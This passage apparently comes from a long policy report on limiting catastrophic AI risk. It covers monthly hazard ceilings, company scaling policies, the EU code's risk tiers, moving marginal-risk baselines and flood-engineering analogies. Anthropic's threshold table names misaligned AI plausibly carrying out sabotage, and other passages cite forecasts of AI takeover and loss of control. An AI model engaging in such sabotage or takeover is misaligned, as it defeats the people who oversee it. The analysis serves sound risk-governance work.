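The path also shows how accurate the assessors would need to be. If their estimates were always half the true hazard, they would first report a breach at month 14.9, almost two months late. If their estimates were ten times too low, they would report it at about month 17.3, by which time the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 57%. The epidemic forecasts differed by much more than a factor of ten, which supports Westover's concern about braking late.

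### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

Gan adds a deadline to the ceiling. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival country could overtake a company that slows down too much. The takeoff can therefore last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

The most capable model must also be under the ceiling. Before any protection, its state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings at 2.9 months each, or at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same protection would take 34.4 months, and no schedule could meet both limits. This is the case whenever productivity is below 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value.

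In general, the takeoff must last at least

T = ln[h(1) / ceiling] / (a × fastest learning rate)

where a is the productivity of safety research relative to the fitted value. Changing the order of the work cannot avoid this minimum, because somebody still has to produce the knowledge. The bound is also generous to the regulator. It allows all computing power to go to safety for the whole period, which would leave nothing for making AI more capable.

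A schedule that can be carried out needs somewhat higher productivity. Gan proposes one in which the company stops advancing for a year and uses all its computing power for safety research, while that computing power quadruples. The company can then follow the original development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. This schedule meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Gan's results don't show whether any schedule can meet them when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value.

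Keeping this promise means that customers receive no service until month 30. Gan estimates that they would lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services, since most of that value comes later, when AI is more capable. If better evidence about safety research let a regulator rule out productivity below the fitted value, the regulator could allow a schedule with 7.5 months of initial safety research, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

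All this assumes that early safety knowledge stays useful for much stronger AI. If half of it is lost during the takeoff, Gan's schedule needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity and fails in the central scenario. This is a serious weakness, because methods that work on one generation of models may not work on the next. A slower takeoff, taking 36 months at full speed with a correspondingly tighter ceiling, would help only a little, lowering the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.50.

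The productivity is fitted to an untested guess, and a different guess could make the two promises incompatible in this scenario. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that its cap would reduce the risk to 60% instead of 40%, the same fitting method would give a productivity about 57% lower. With the ceiling still at 0.0492, the minimum takeoff would then be more than 31 months, just over the limit.

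### Total risk under a monthly ceiling

A ceiling limits the hazard at each moment, as some limits for nuclear reactors do, but the total risk also depends on how long the hazard stays at the ceiling. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The ceiling and the deadline by themselves therefore guarantee very little about the total risk.

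Total risk depends heavily on how a company complies with the ceiling. Gan simulates two companies that obey the same ceiling and finish in 30 months. The first continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It spends about 17 months at the ceiling, and its total risk is 64.5%. The second does a year of safety research first and uses spare computing power for safety afterwards. Its total risk is 2% at the same productivity.

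The cap also does worse against simpler rules than the AI Futures Project expects. In Gan's central scenario, the company that slows down only at the ceiling reduces the risk by 10.5 percentage points, while fixed shares of computing power with the same maximum delay reduce it by 58.6, because they move more computing power to safety from the beginning. The AI Futures Project argues that fixed shares mostly add time early in the takeoff, when it is less useful because more capable AI could help with safety research later.

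The disagreement is largely about whether safety research gets easier as AI improves. When Gan assumes safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the ceiling reduces the risk by 65 points and fixed shares reduce it by 63. Measuring how productive safety research is with successive models would therefore help regulators choose between a risk cap and a rule about computing power.

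If safety research is weak, a ceiling can raise the total risk, because a company spends so many months at the reduced hazard that their combined risk exceeds the original danger. Gan finds that when safety research is half as productive as the fitted value and the full-speed risk is held at 75%, the ceiling raises the total to about 82%. This result depends on keeping the 75% fixed. If weaker safety research also makes the full-speed path more dangerous, the full-speed risk is 93.5% and the ceiling lowers it to 88%, but the takeoff arrives almost 33 months late.

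### Lower estimates of the full-speed risk

Many people would consider 75% far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. These estimates are for somewhat different questions, so they show a range of opinion but are not direct substitutes for the 75%.

Gan reran the scenario with lower risks and chose a new ceiling each time, so that slowing down just enough to comply would still use the full year of delay. The last column below instead keeps the original ceiling and scales down the whole full-speed path.

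| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling, all companies | Matching ceiling per company | When the path crosses 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 a month | 1.6% | Month 13.1 |
| 25% | 0.0102 a month | 0.34% | Month 16.5 |
| 10% | 0.0037 a month | 0.12% | Month 17.6 |
| 5% | 0.0018 a month | 0.06% | Never |

The minimum productivity for meeting both limits is 0.57 in every row of Gan's calculation. When the full-speed risk is lower, the final hazard and the matching ceiling fall by the same proportion, so the final model's hazard must still be 57 times lower. The conflict is therefore the same for someone who thinks AI is much safer than the AI Futures Project does, as long as the ceiling becomes stricter too.

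With a fixed ceiling, the conflict can disappear. If the full-speed risk is 5%, the final hazard is about 0.044 a month, so a limit of 0.0492 never restricts anyone. A cap of about 1% per company per month is therefore demanding for people who expect a 75% risk but barely restrictive for those who expect 5%. Assessors with such different views would disagree about whether a company has to slow down, even with the same evidence about its models.

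### Competing companies and countries

The calculations so far assume that everyone follows the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a related model in which three companies compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy what all three hope to gain, but each company considers only its own loss. Each therefore develops AI faster than the three would choose together.

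The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also adopt a risk limit voluntarily. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule at the same pace would reduce it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction. A common rule has a smaller benefit if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the rule reduces it to about 4%.

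Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but the accord sets no penalties, no cap on risk and no limit on the speed of development. Even if it led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall only to 54%, partly because safer development makes racing more attractive. The accord does create some of the auditing that a cap would need.

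A cap in one country can also backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and doesn't slow down. The cap lowers the leading country's own risk from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap delays the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, which gives the rival time to build very capable and poorly protected systems.

That increase depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff, so delaying the leader prolongs the danger. If the rival's systems stay dangerous until the rival completes its own takeoff, the global risk is about 99% with or without the cap. The cap then adds almost no risk, but it also provides almost no protection unless the rival slows down too.

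## Company frameworks and the EU code

The monthly cap is only a proposal, and it depends on numerical risk estimates that outside assessors don't yet publish. The rules that AI companies and the European Union already have rely mostly on capability thresholds. A company tests what a model can do, and if the model passes a stated level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

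A series of such thresholds works as a coarse capability-conditional curve. In an early template for company policies, the evaluator METR describes a tier at which "the risk would be unacceptable, without adequate safety and security measures". Each threshold therefore represents a presumed frequency of severe harm without safeguards, although companies rarely state it. The presumed risk is constant between thresholds, so the curve has only a few steps for each type of harm.

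### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that companies first specify how much risk is tolerable. For example, a risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The company then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's capabilities to the harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability becomes the capability threshold. In the notation used for capability-conditional curves, it is the lowest c at which F(N given c), without safeguards, is above the limit.

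In the epidemic forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues, the median respondent put the risk of a very large outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% do, and 1.3% if 50% do. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a risk of 0.5%. A straight line between the first two points gives a capability threshold of 15% of novices. If the regulator will tolerate 1%, the threshold rises to about 38%. In the earlier survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the median expert thought that model protections and DNA screening would cut a risk of 1.25% to 0.4%, below both limits.

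Choosing different forecasters would give a very different threshold. The middle half of the answers to the follow-up survey spanned a factor of 200. At the high end, the world is already over the 0.5% limit, and at the low end, AI might never reach it.

Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about individual models. Testing a model is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause. They cite a precedent in US nuclear regulation, where officials use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. They give a smaller role to thresholds on computing power, because a company can measure computing power before training but it is a poor indicator of danger. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that need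 closer attention.

Koessler and colleagues' best argument for setting the limit first is that it prevents motivated reasoning. A company that has spent a lot on a model will find it easy to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Stating the limit as a risk also leaves the company free to replace one safeguard with a better one. But a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates, and somebody has to decide how much harm the benefits of AI can justify.

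Researchers have since worked on parts of this procedure. For example, SaferAI's cyberattack models cover the step from capability to expected loss. The tolerable level of risk is still mostly unspecified.

### Risk tolerances in company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. The agreement let them define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

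Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 39% on risk analysis, its lowest score in any area, compared with 75% on governance.

If a company doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate, nobody outside it can check whether a capability threshold is in the right place. The threshold might be worded identically whether the unprotected risk at that point is 0.1% a year or 5% a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company policies, found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

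Stelling and colleagues did the assessment at SaferAI, using criteria based on a framework that one of them, Campos, had helped to propose. A company with a sensible but different approach could therefore score badly. The scores also measure companies' written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. But checking whether a document contains a measurable limit is fairly easy, so the finding about tolerances depends less on the scorers' judgement than the overall ranking does.

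### Capability tiers and forecasts in the EU code

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance. Its safety chapter uses both a capability index and a time index.

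The code links risk to capability through risk tiers. For each systemic risk, a company must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates. A company can use a different kind of criterion for some risks, but not for the four the code lists by name: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

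The time index comes from a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions. After releasing a model, it must try to collect information that would improve the forecast.

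The code therefore calls for both components of a time-indexed curve. The forecast gives the chance that a capability level is in use by a certain date. Under a separate measure, the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, which corresponds to F(N given c). But the company doesn't have to combine the two, and often couldn't, because the code allows risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied by a probability.

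Each company also forecasts only its own models, whereas the public is exposed to the most dangerous model anyone has. Suppose three companies each forecast a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 66%. If their progress depends entirely on the same discoveries, the chance could be as low as 30%. The EU's AI Office receives the frameworks and could make this calculation, but it would first need comparable tiers from each company.

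The EU code requires companies to reassess risk both after certain events and at regular intervals. A company must complete a full assessment before it releases a model. It must update the assessment if the case for safety weakens, for example because the model gains new tools, people start using it differently or a serious incident occurs. For each of its most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, the company will replace it with a stronger model within a month, or the existing model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. The company must also review its whole framework at least once a year, taking into account how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

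Two further rules deal with change between assessments. The company must act if a risk is acceptable now but is expected to become unacceptable soon, and it must leave a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment. A hazard that doubles every year rises by 41% in the six months between updates, which a modest margin would cover, but one that doubles every three months quadruples in that time. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. METR (2025), in a sample framework written for the code, suggests basing it on how uncertain the assessment is.

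The experts who chaired the drafting doubted whether the AI Office could supervise all this. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that nobody there had the job of following progress at the frontier of AI, and asked for a foresight unit. Without such staff, the office would find it hard to tell a careful forecast from one that suits the company. Outsiders can do even less, because companies need only publish a summary of their frameworks, and only when doing so helps assess or reduce the risk. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

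### Anthropic's threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds.

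| Threshold | What AI systems can do at this level |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Take the place of the few specialists who could design them |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
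| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |

Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument at each threshold that their systems will not lead to catastrophe, but it does not specify what probability would make an argument strong enough.

The fourth threshold is unusual because a company can meet it through the speed of progress alone. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically faster if it observes or expects twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without such help. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power (which counts both better hardware and better methods) by 9, a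 year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

A threshold on the level of capability determines which safeguards a model needs now, while one on the rate of progress shows when little time remains to build the next ones. Suppose that at the current pace, a company will reach the next dangerous level in 12 months, and the safeguards for it take nine months to build. If the pace doubles, the company will reach that level in six months, and the safeguards will be three months late unless it delays the model.

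Faster progress also makes risk assessments go out of date sooner. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds analyses when a model is much more capable or risky than those already covered. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month-old report misses as much progress as used to take a year.

METR's reviews of these reports show why the extra threshold was needed. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaced researchers. A threshold set only at full replacement would miss that acceleration.

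The August report raised a narrower problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. The private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a value above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

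In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about the hazard from existing models, while the second is about how quickly that hazard may change.

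METR published its own estimate at the same time. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. In the example above, a factor of 1.1 means the next level arrives after 10.9 months, when the safeguards are ready, while a factor of 1.4 means it arrives after 8.6 months, slightly before they are ready.

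With a range that wide, the result of a yes-or-no threshold at exactly two depends heavily on the choice of method. Better data may not come soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

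Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. Waiting for observation would largely defeat the purpose of an early warning, since models keep improving during the several generations it takes to confirm a sustained doubling. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. A company about to sell shares may also have reasons to publicly predict rapid progress, so the announcement does not clearly go against its interests.

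The decision has limited consequences. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that cross the threshold. It has also promised to delay such a model until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Anthropic says it limited this promise because, if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous. On this view, the relevant measure for a company is marginal risk, meaning how much its own model changes the risk given the AI systems that already exist.

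Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company achieves by withholding one model, but it is a poor limit on total risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and companies may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If three companies each release four models a year and every model uses the full allowance, the yearly risk rises to about 0.31% after one year.

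| End of year | Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.10% |
| 1 | 12 | 10% | 0.31% |
| 2 | 24 | 10% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 36 | 10% | 3.1% |

After three years the risk is 31 times as high, and every release has passed. With a baseline fixed at the original 0.1%, the second release would have failed.

Total risk can also rise when every release has a marginal risk of zero. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and access to either one is enough for an attacker. The yearly risk is 0.1% with neither model and 1% with one or both. If only one company withdraws its model, the risk stays at 1%, so each can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. Together, the two models add 0.9 percentage points that neither company's report includes.

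Anthropic defines marginal analysis as a comparison with the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. But if competitors continue only because they make the same calculation about Anthropic, a common rule could avoid those risks, even though no single company can. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

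Anthropic's policy contains some protection against this. The company must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even where its contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. The policy's threshold for novel weapons also has a fixed baseline. Anthropic suggests comparing a model's help with a world that has only the best AI systems of 2023, so that newer systems from competitors don't make the help look smaller.

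The threshold for the rate of progress needs a fixed baseline for the same reason. Suppose progress becomes 1.5 times as fast every year. A company that compared each year with the one before would never observe a doubling, although progress would be 2.25 times as fast after two years and five times as fast after four. Anthropic avoids this by comparing the current rate with the rate before AI contributed significantly to progress.

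Under the EU code, a company has to show that the risk from its own model is acceptable, and it can't justify that risk by pointing to what competitors have released. But the code doesn't require it to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little. However, once one company publishes a strong model, the code no longer requires other companies to protect their weaker models against theft.

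The AI Act also has a moving baseline, because it ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older model can fall behind the frontier while remaining as dangerous as before, or becoming more dangerous as more people use it. The drafting chairs wanted the obligations to stay focused on the frontier and expected them to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They had a practical reason to narrow the group, since they estimated that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years.

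The code's shortcut for models no riskier than a "safe reference model" could cause a similar drift. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, but the company can disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If each accepted model became the reference for the next, these increases could add up. The danger is smaller than in the table because a reference model released since the code's publication must have had its own full assessment.

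### The case for qualitative thresholds

Much depends on the risk a company tolerates, but a number is not always the best way to state it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates where researchers can model the risk, but not where the error bars are unacceptably large. In those cases, it prefers a systematic description of how harm could occur. The epidemic forecasts are an example of the problem. Whether a model met a limit of 0.5% would depend on the choice of forecaster, so the limit would be less precise than it looked.

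The comparison with aviation and nuclear power also has weaknesses. Engineers in those industries improved their methods by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that AI companies may not have that opportunity if the first serious failure is irreversible. An airliner has a known purpose and a natural unit of exposure, the flight hour, but general-purpose AI has no such unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address systems built for narrow tasks, and that methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose systems remain immature. Some people who misuse AI will also look for ways around the safeguards, a problem that engineers do not face with mechanical failures such as metal fatigue.

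A capability threshold avoids some of these difficulties. A company can use tests and laboratory trials to decide whether AI significantly helps novices make a biological weapon. It doesn't have to know how many novices want one, which is the most uncertain part of Righetti's model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks for a convincing argument instead of a fixed checklist. It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

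But qualitative wording leaves the uncertainty in place. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Whether that is "significant" help depends on how much extra risk a company will accept, which it must decide even if it never publishes a figure. Companies also still have an incentive to reach a reassuring conclusion. The judgement METR criticised in the February report was expressed in words, and adding a percentage would not have strengthened the weak survey behind it.

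Capability thresholds are probably the better trigger for decisions about particular models, as Koessler and colleagues suggested, because companies can test them. Companies could still publish the risk they tolerate as a broad range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year for harm of a stated severity. The EU code already accepts ranges as risk estimates. Even a range that wide would show whether a company had become more tolerant from one version of its policy to the next.

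## Changing hazards in flood design, nuclear power and air traffic

Like AI developers, flood engineers, nuclear operators and air traffic regulators have to limit hazards that change. Flood engineers design walls to last fifty years while the climate and the land around them change. Nuclear operators take safety equipment out of service for repairs, which can make a reactor far more dangerous for a few hours. European air traffic regulators had to set a limit while traffic was growing. All three can misjudge the hazard if they assume a single constant frequency. Nuclear operators and air traffic regulators adopted limits that allow for the change. Flood researchers have proposed a measure that also allows for it, but much of flood engineering still assumes a constant hazard.

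### The 100-year flood in a changing climate

A 100-year flood is a water level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. If that chance stays constant, the average wait for such a flood is 100 years, and a century contains one on average. The chance of at least one flood above the T-year level during N years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

For a 100-year flood and a house that stands for 50 years, this gives about 40%.

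These descriptions no longer agree when the yearly chance changes. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of exceeding a certain level this year, and that chance grows by 3% of its value every year. Based on this year's chance, a flood above that level is a 100-year flood. But the average wait for one is only about 40 years, and the expected number over the next hundred years is about six.

*Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) gives a milder example, in which a flood that comes once in 100 years on average in the climate of 2015 might come once in 90 years in the climate of 2065 and once in 70 years in that of 2100. A dike in use from 2015 to 2064 would then face a different risk from an identical dike in use from 2065 to 2114, so to calculate a dike's risk an engineer needs to know which years it will be in use as well as how many.

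Other researchers had proposed adapting the old definition. One proposal defined the 100-year level as the level that floods would exceed once, on average, over the next 100 years. Rootzén and Katz point out that this always gives about a 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of at least one such flood in that period, which is far too high if a flood would be catastrophic. Another proposal kept the average wait as the measure, but that wait also depends on what happens after the structure is gone. For a hypothetical dike with a fifty-year life, Rootzén and Katz calculate an average wait of 251 years if the climate trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops when the dike's life ends, even though the risk during those fifty years is the same in both cases.

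### Design life level

Rootzén and Katz propose that engineers instead state the years in which a structure will be in use and the chance of failure they accept over that whole period. If p_t is the chance that the highest water of year t exceeds a given level, the design life level is the level at which

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n) = accepted risk

If the years are independent, the product is the chance that no flood exceeds that level in n years. When the yearly chances of exceeding it are small, their sum is close to the cumulative hazard.

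For example, a town wants a flood wall with at most a 5% chance of overflowing in 50 years. A 3-metre wall matches today's 100-year flood, and each additional metre makes an overflow ten times less likely. The table shows how high the wall has to be if the yearly chance of an overflow grows at different rates.

| Yearly growth in flood chance | Wall height for a 5% risk | Chance in the first year | Chance in the last year | 50-year risk with a 4.0 m wall |
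|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 m | 1 in 975 | 1 in 975 | 5% |
| 1% | 4.1 m | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 770 | 6% |
| 3% | 4.3 m | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 520 | 11% |
| 5% | 4.6 m | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 370 | 19% |

A wall designed for growth of 3% a year is safer than a yearly standard of 1 in 975 requires at first, but less safe than it requires by the end. The design life level permits this because it limits only the total risk over the wall's life. An inspector who checked the wall against a fixed yearly limit could therefore pass it in its first decade and fail it in its last, even though it was performing as designed.

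Slow change has a modest effect. In Rootzén and Katz's dike example, the typical highest water level of the year and its variation both grow by 0.2% of their starting values each year. To keep the risk over 2015 to 2064 at 5%, the dike has to withstand 11.5 metres of water, compared with 10.9 metres in a constant climate. Their formula implies that a 10.9-metre dike would have a risk of about 6.5% in the changing climate.

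Rootzén and Katz also offer a version that caps the chance of failure in the worst single year. Keeping that chance at or below 0.1% in every year from 2015 to 2064 requires a 12.0-metre dike, which has a total risk of failure of about 4% over the period. The proposed monthly cap on AI risk is the same kind of limit. Rootzén and Katz consider the risk over the whole period the most informative single number, but they recommend plotting the yearly chances as well.

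One of their real examples, on unusually warm winters in Fort Collins, Colorado, shows why the plot is needed. They estimated a 10% chance that the temperature would stay above 24°F throughout at least one winter between 2021 and 2100. The yearly chance was negligible in 2021 but 2.1% in 2100, so the final winter alone accounts for about a fifth of the eighty-year hazard. A yearly average over the whole period would be about sixteen times too low for 2100.

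Some decisions about floods can be revised as the risk changes. Dam operators can lower the water behind a dam, and Rootzén and Katz suggest guiding them with a plot of how the water level with a fixed yearly chance of being exceeded changes over time. But the height of a wall is hard to change, and redrawing the official flood plain every year would be impractical. Decisions to release AI models also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The risk assessment for a downloadable model therefore has to cover many years of use, during which attackers may get better at using it and defenders may get better at stopping them.

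### The dispute over stationarity

In 2008 Milly and colleagues declared that "stationarity is dead", meaning that water managers could no longer assume a constant hazard. Rootzén and Katz cite work on American rivers by Vogel and colleagues, who found that in many regions the flood of a given rarity was becoming two to five times as large, or more, within a decade. Vogel and colleagues put this down to changes in land use, water use and climate, which are difficult to separate.

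Engineering practice changed much less. *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a British government review, found that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges still assumed a constant hazard. Only average sea level was routinely treated as changing. The review warned that if the assumption is wrong, flood estimates may be biased and defences inadequate.

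Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, argue that dropping the assumption of a constant hazard can make estimates worse. A model with a changing hazard has more parameters, all estimated from the same short flood record. Once an analyst accounts for the uncertainty in all of them, the estimate may be less useful than one from a simpler model. For practical design, they recommend keeping models with a constant hazard and properly assessing their uncertainty.

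That assessment has to allow for persistence, the tendency of wet years to follow wet years. With strong persistence, a river can have several decades of worse flooding and then return to normal without any change in the underlying hazard. Someone who fits a rising trend to those decades and extends it for another fifty years will overestimate the risk.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, propose a test for when to use a model in which flood hazard changes over time. If hydrologists know how a river's surroundings have changed, for example how much of the land has become urban, they should include that in the model because it reduces uncertainty. Otherwise, they should treat the unknown conditions as random and keep the hazard constant.

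Rootzén and Katz's own data partly support the sceptics. They used 75 years of rainfall records from Manjimup, a town in Western Australia where winters have become drier, to estimate a 5% chance that the wettest winter day between 2011 and 2060 would bring more than 121 mm of rain. The standard error of the 121 mm estimate is 36 mm, so a rough 95% range runs from 50 to 190 mm. By comparison, their fitted trend lowers the typical yearly maximum by less than 10 mm between 2004 and 2060.

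However, most of that uncertainty comes from the parameter for how quickly heavier rain becomes rarer, which a constant model needs too. Raising this parameter by one standard error increases the estimate from 121 mm to about 166 mm, while changing the slope of the trend by one standard error moves the estimate by only about 5 mm. In this case, the additional parameter adds little uncertainty, provided that the trend is a straight line.

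That condition is hard to check. Rootzén and Katz acknowledge that trends that look almost identical in the record can lead to very different futures. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood has risen from 0.1% to 0.2% in thirty years. The chance of a flood in the next fifty years is 13% if the yearly chance keeps rising by the same amount each year, and 17% if it instead doubles every thirty years. The two trends differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point at the middle of the record, so no statistical test could tell them apart.

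The difference is much larger when the record is short compared with the forecast. Suppose the yearly chance of some AI-related disaster has risen from 0.1% to 0.2% in a single year. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the risk over the next five years is about 2%, but if it keeps doubling every year, the risk is about 9%. The forecast here is five times as long as the record, compared with less than twice as long in the flood example. There is also no record of AI disasters to fit either trend to, so the starting figures would be estimates too.

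Serinaldi and Kilsby's advice to keep the hazard constant is still a poor fit for AI. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% adds up to 0.5% over five years if it stays constant, 3% if it doubles each year and 11% if it triples. An analyst who can't tell doubling from tripling is uncertain by a factor of almost four, but both figures are at least six times the constant estimate. The added uncertainty justifies reporting a wide range, but it doesn't justify using the constant estimate, which is too low under every plausible trend.

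AI partly meets Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's test. Researchers have good records of some things that change the risk, such as benchmark scores and the number of people using AI, much as hydrologists have records of urban growth. But hydrologists also have physical models of how paving over fields affects a river. For AI, the corresponding step is from a test score to the frequency of real harm, and the epidemic forecasters' estimates and the laboratory trial's results conflicted on that step.

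Rootzén and Katz have no general rule for handling doubt about the model. They suggest changing its assumptions to see how much the answer moves, and accepting a smaller risk where doubt is large, though they ask how much smaller. They also advise engineers to plan from the start to strengthen structures later and to update their estimates regularly. A town could, for example, build a flood wall on foundations that would support a higher one. For AI, the equivalent would be to develop stronger safeguards before a model's capabilities require them.

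### Average and momentary risk in a nuclear reactor

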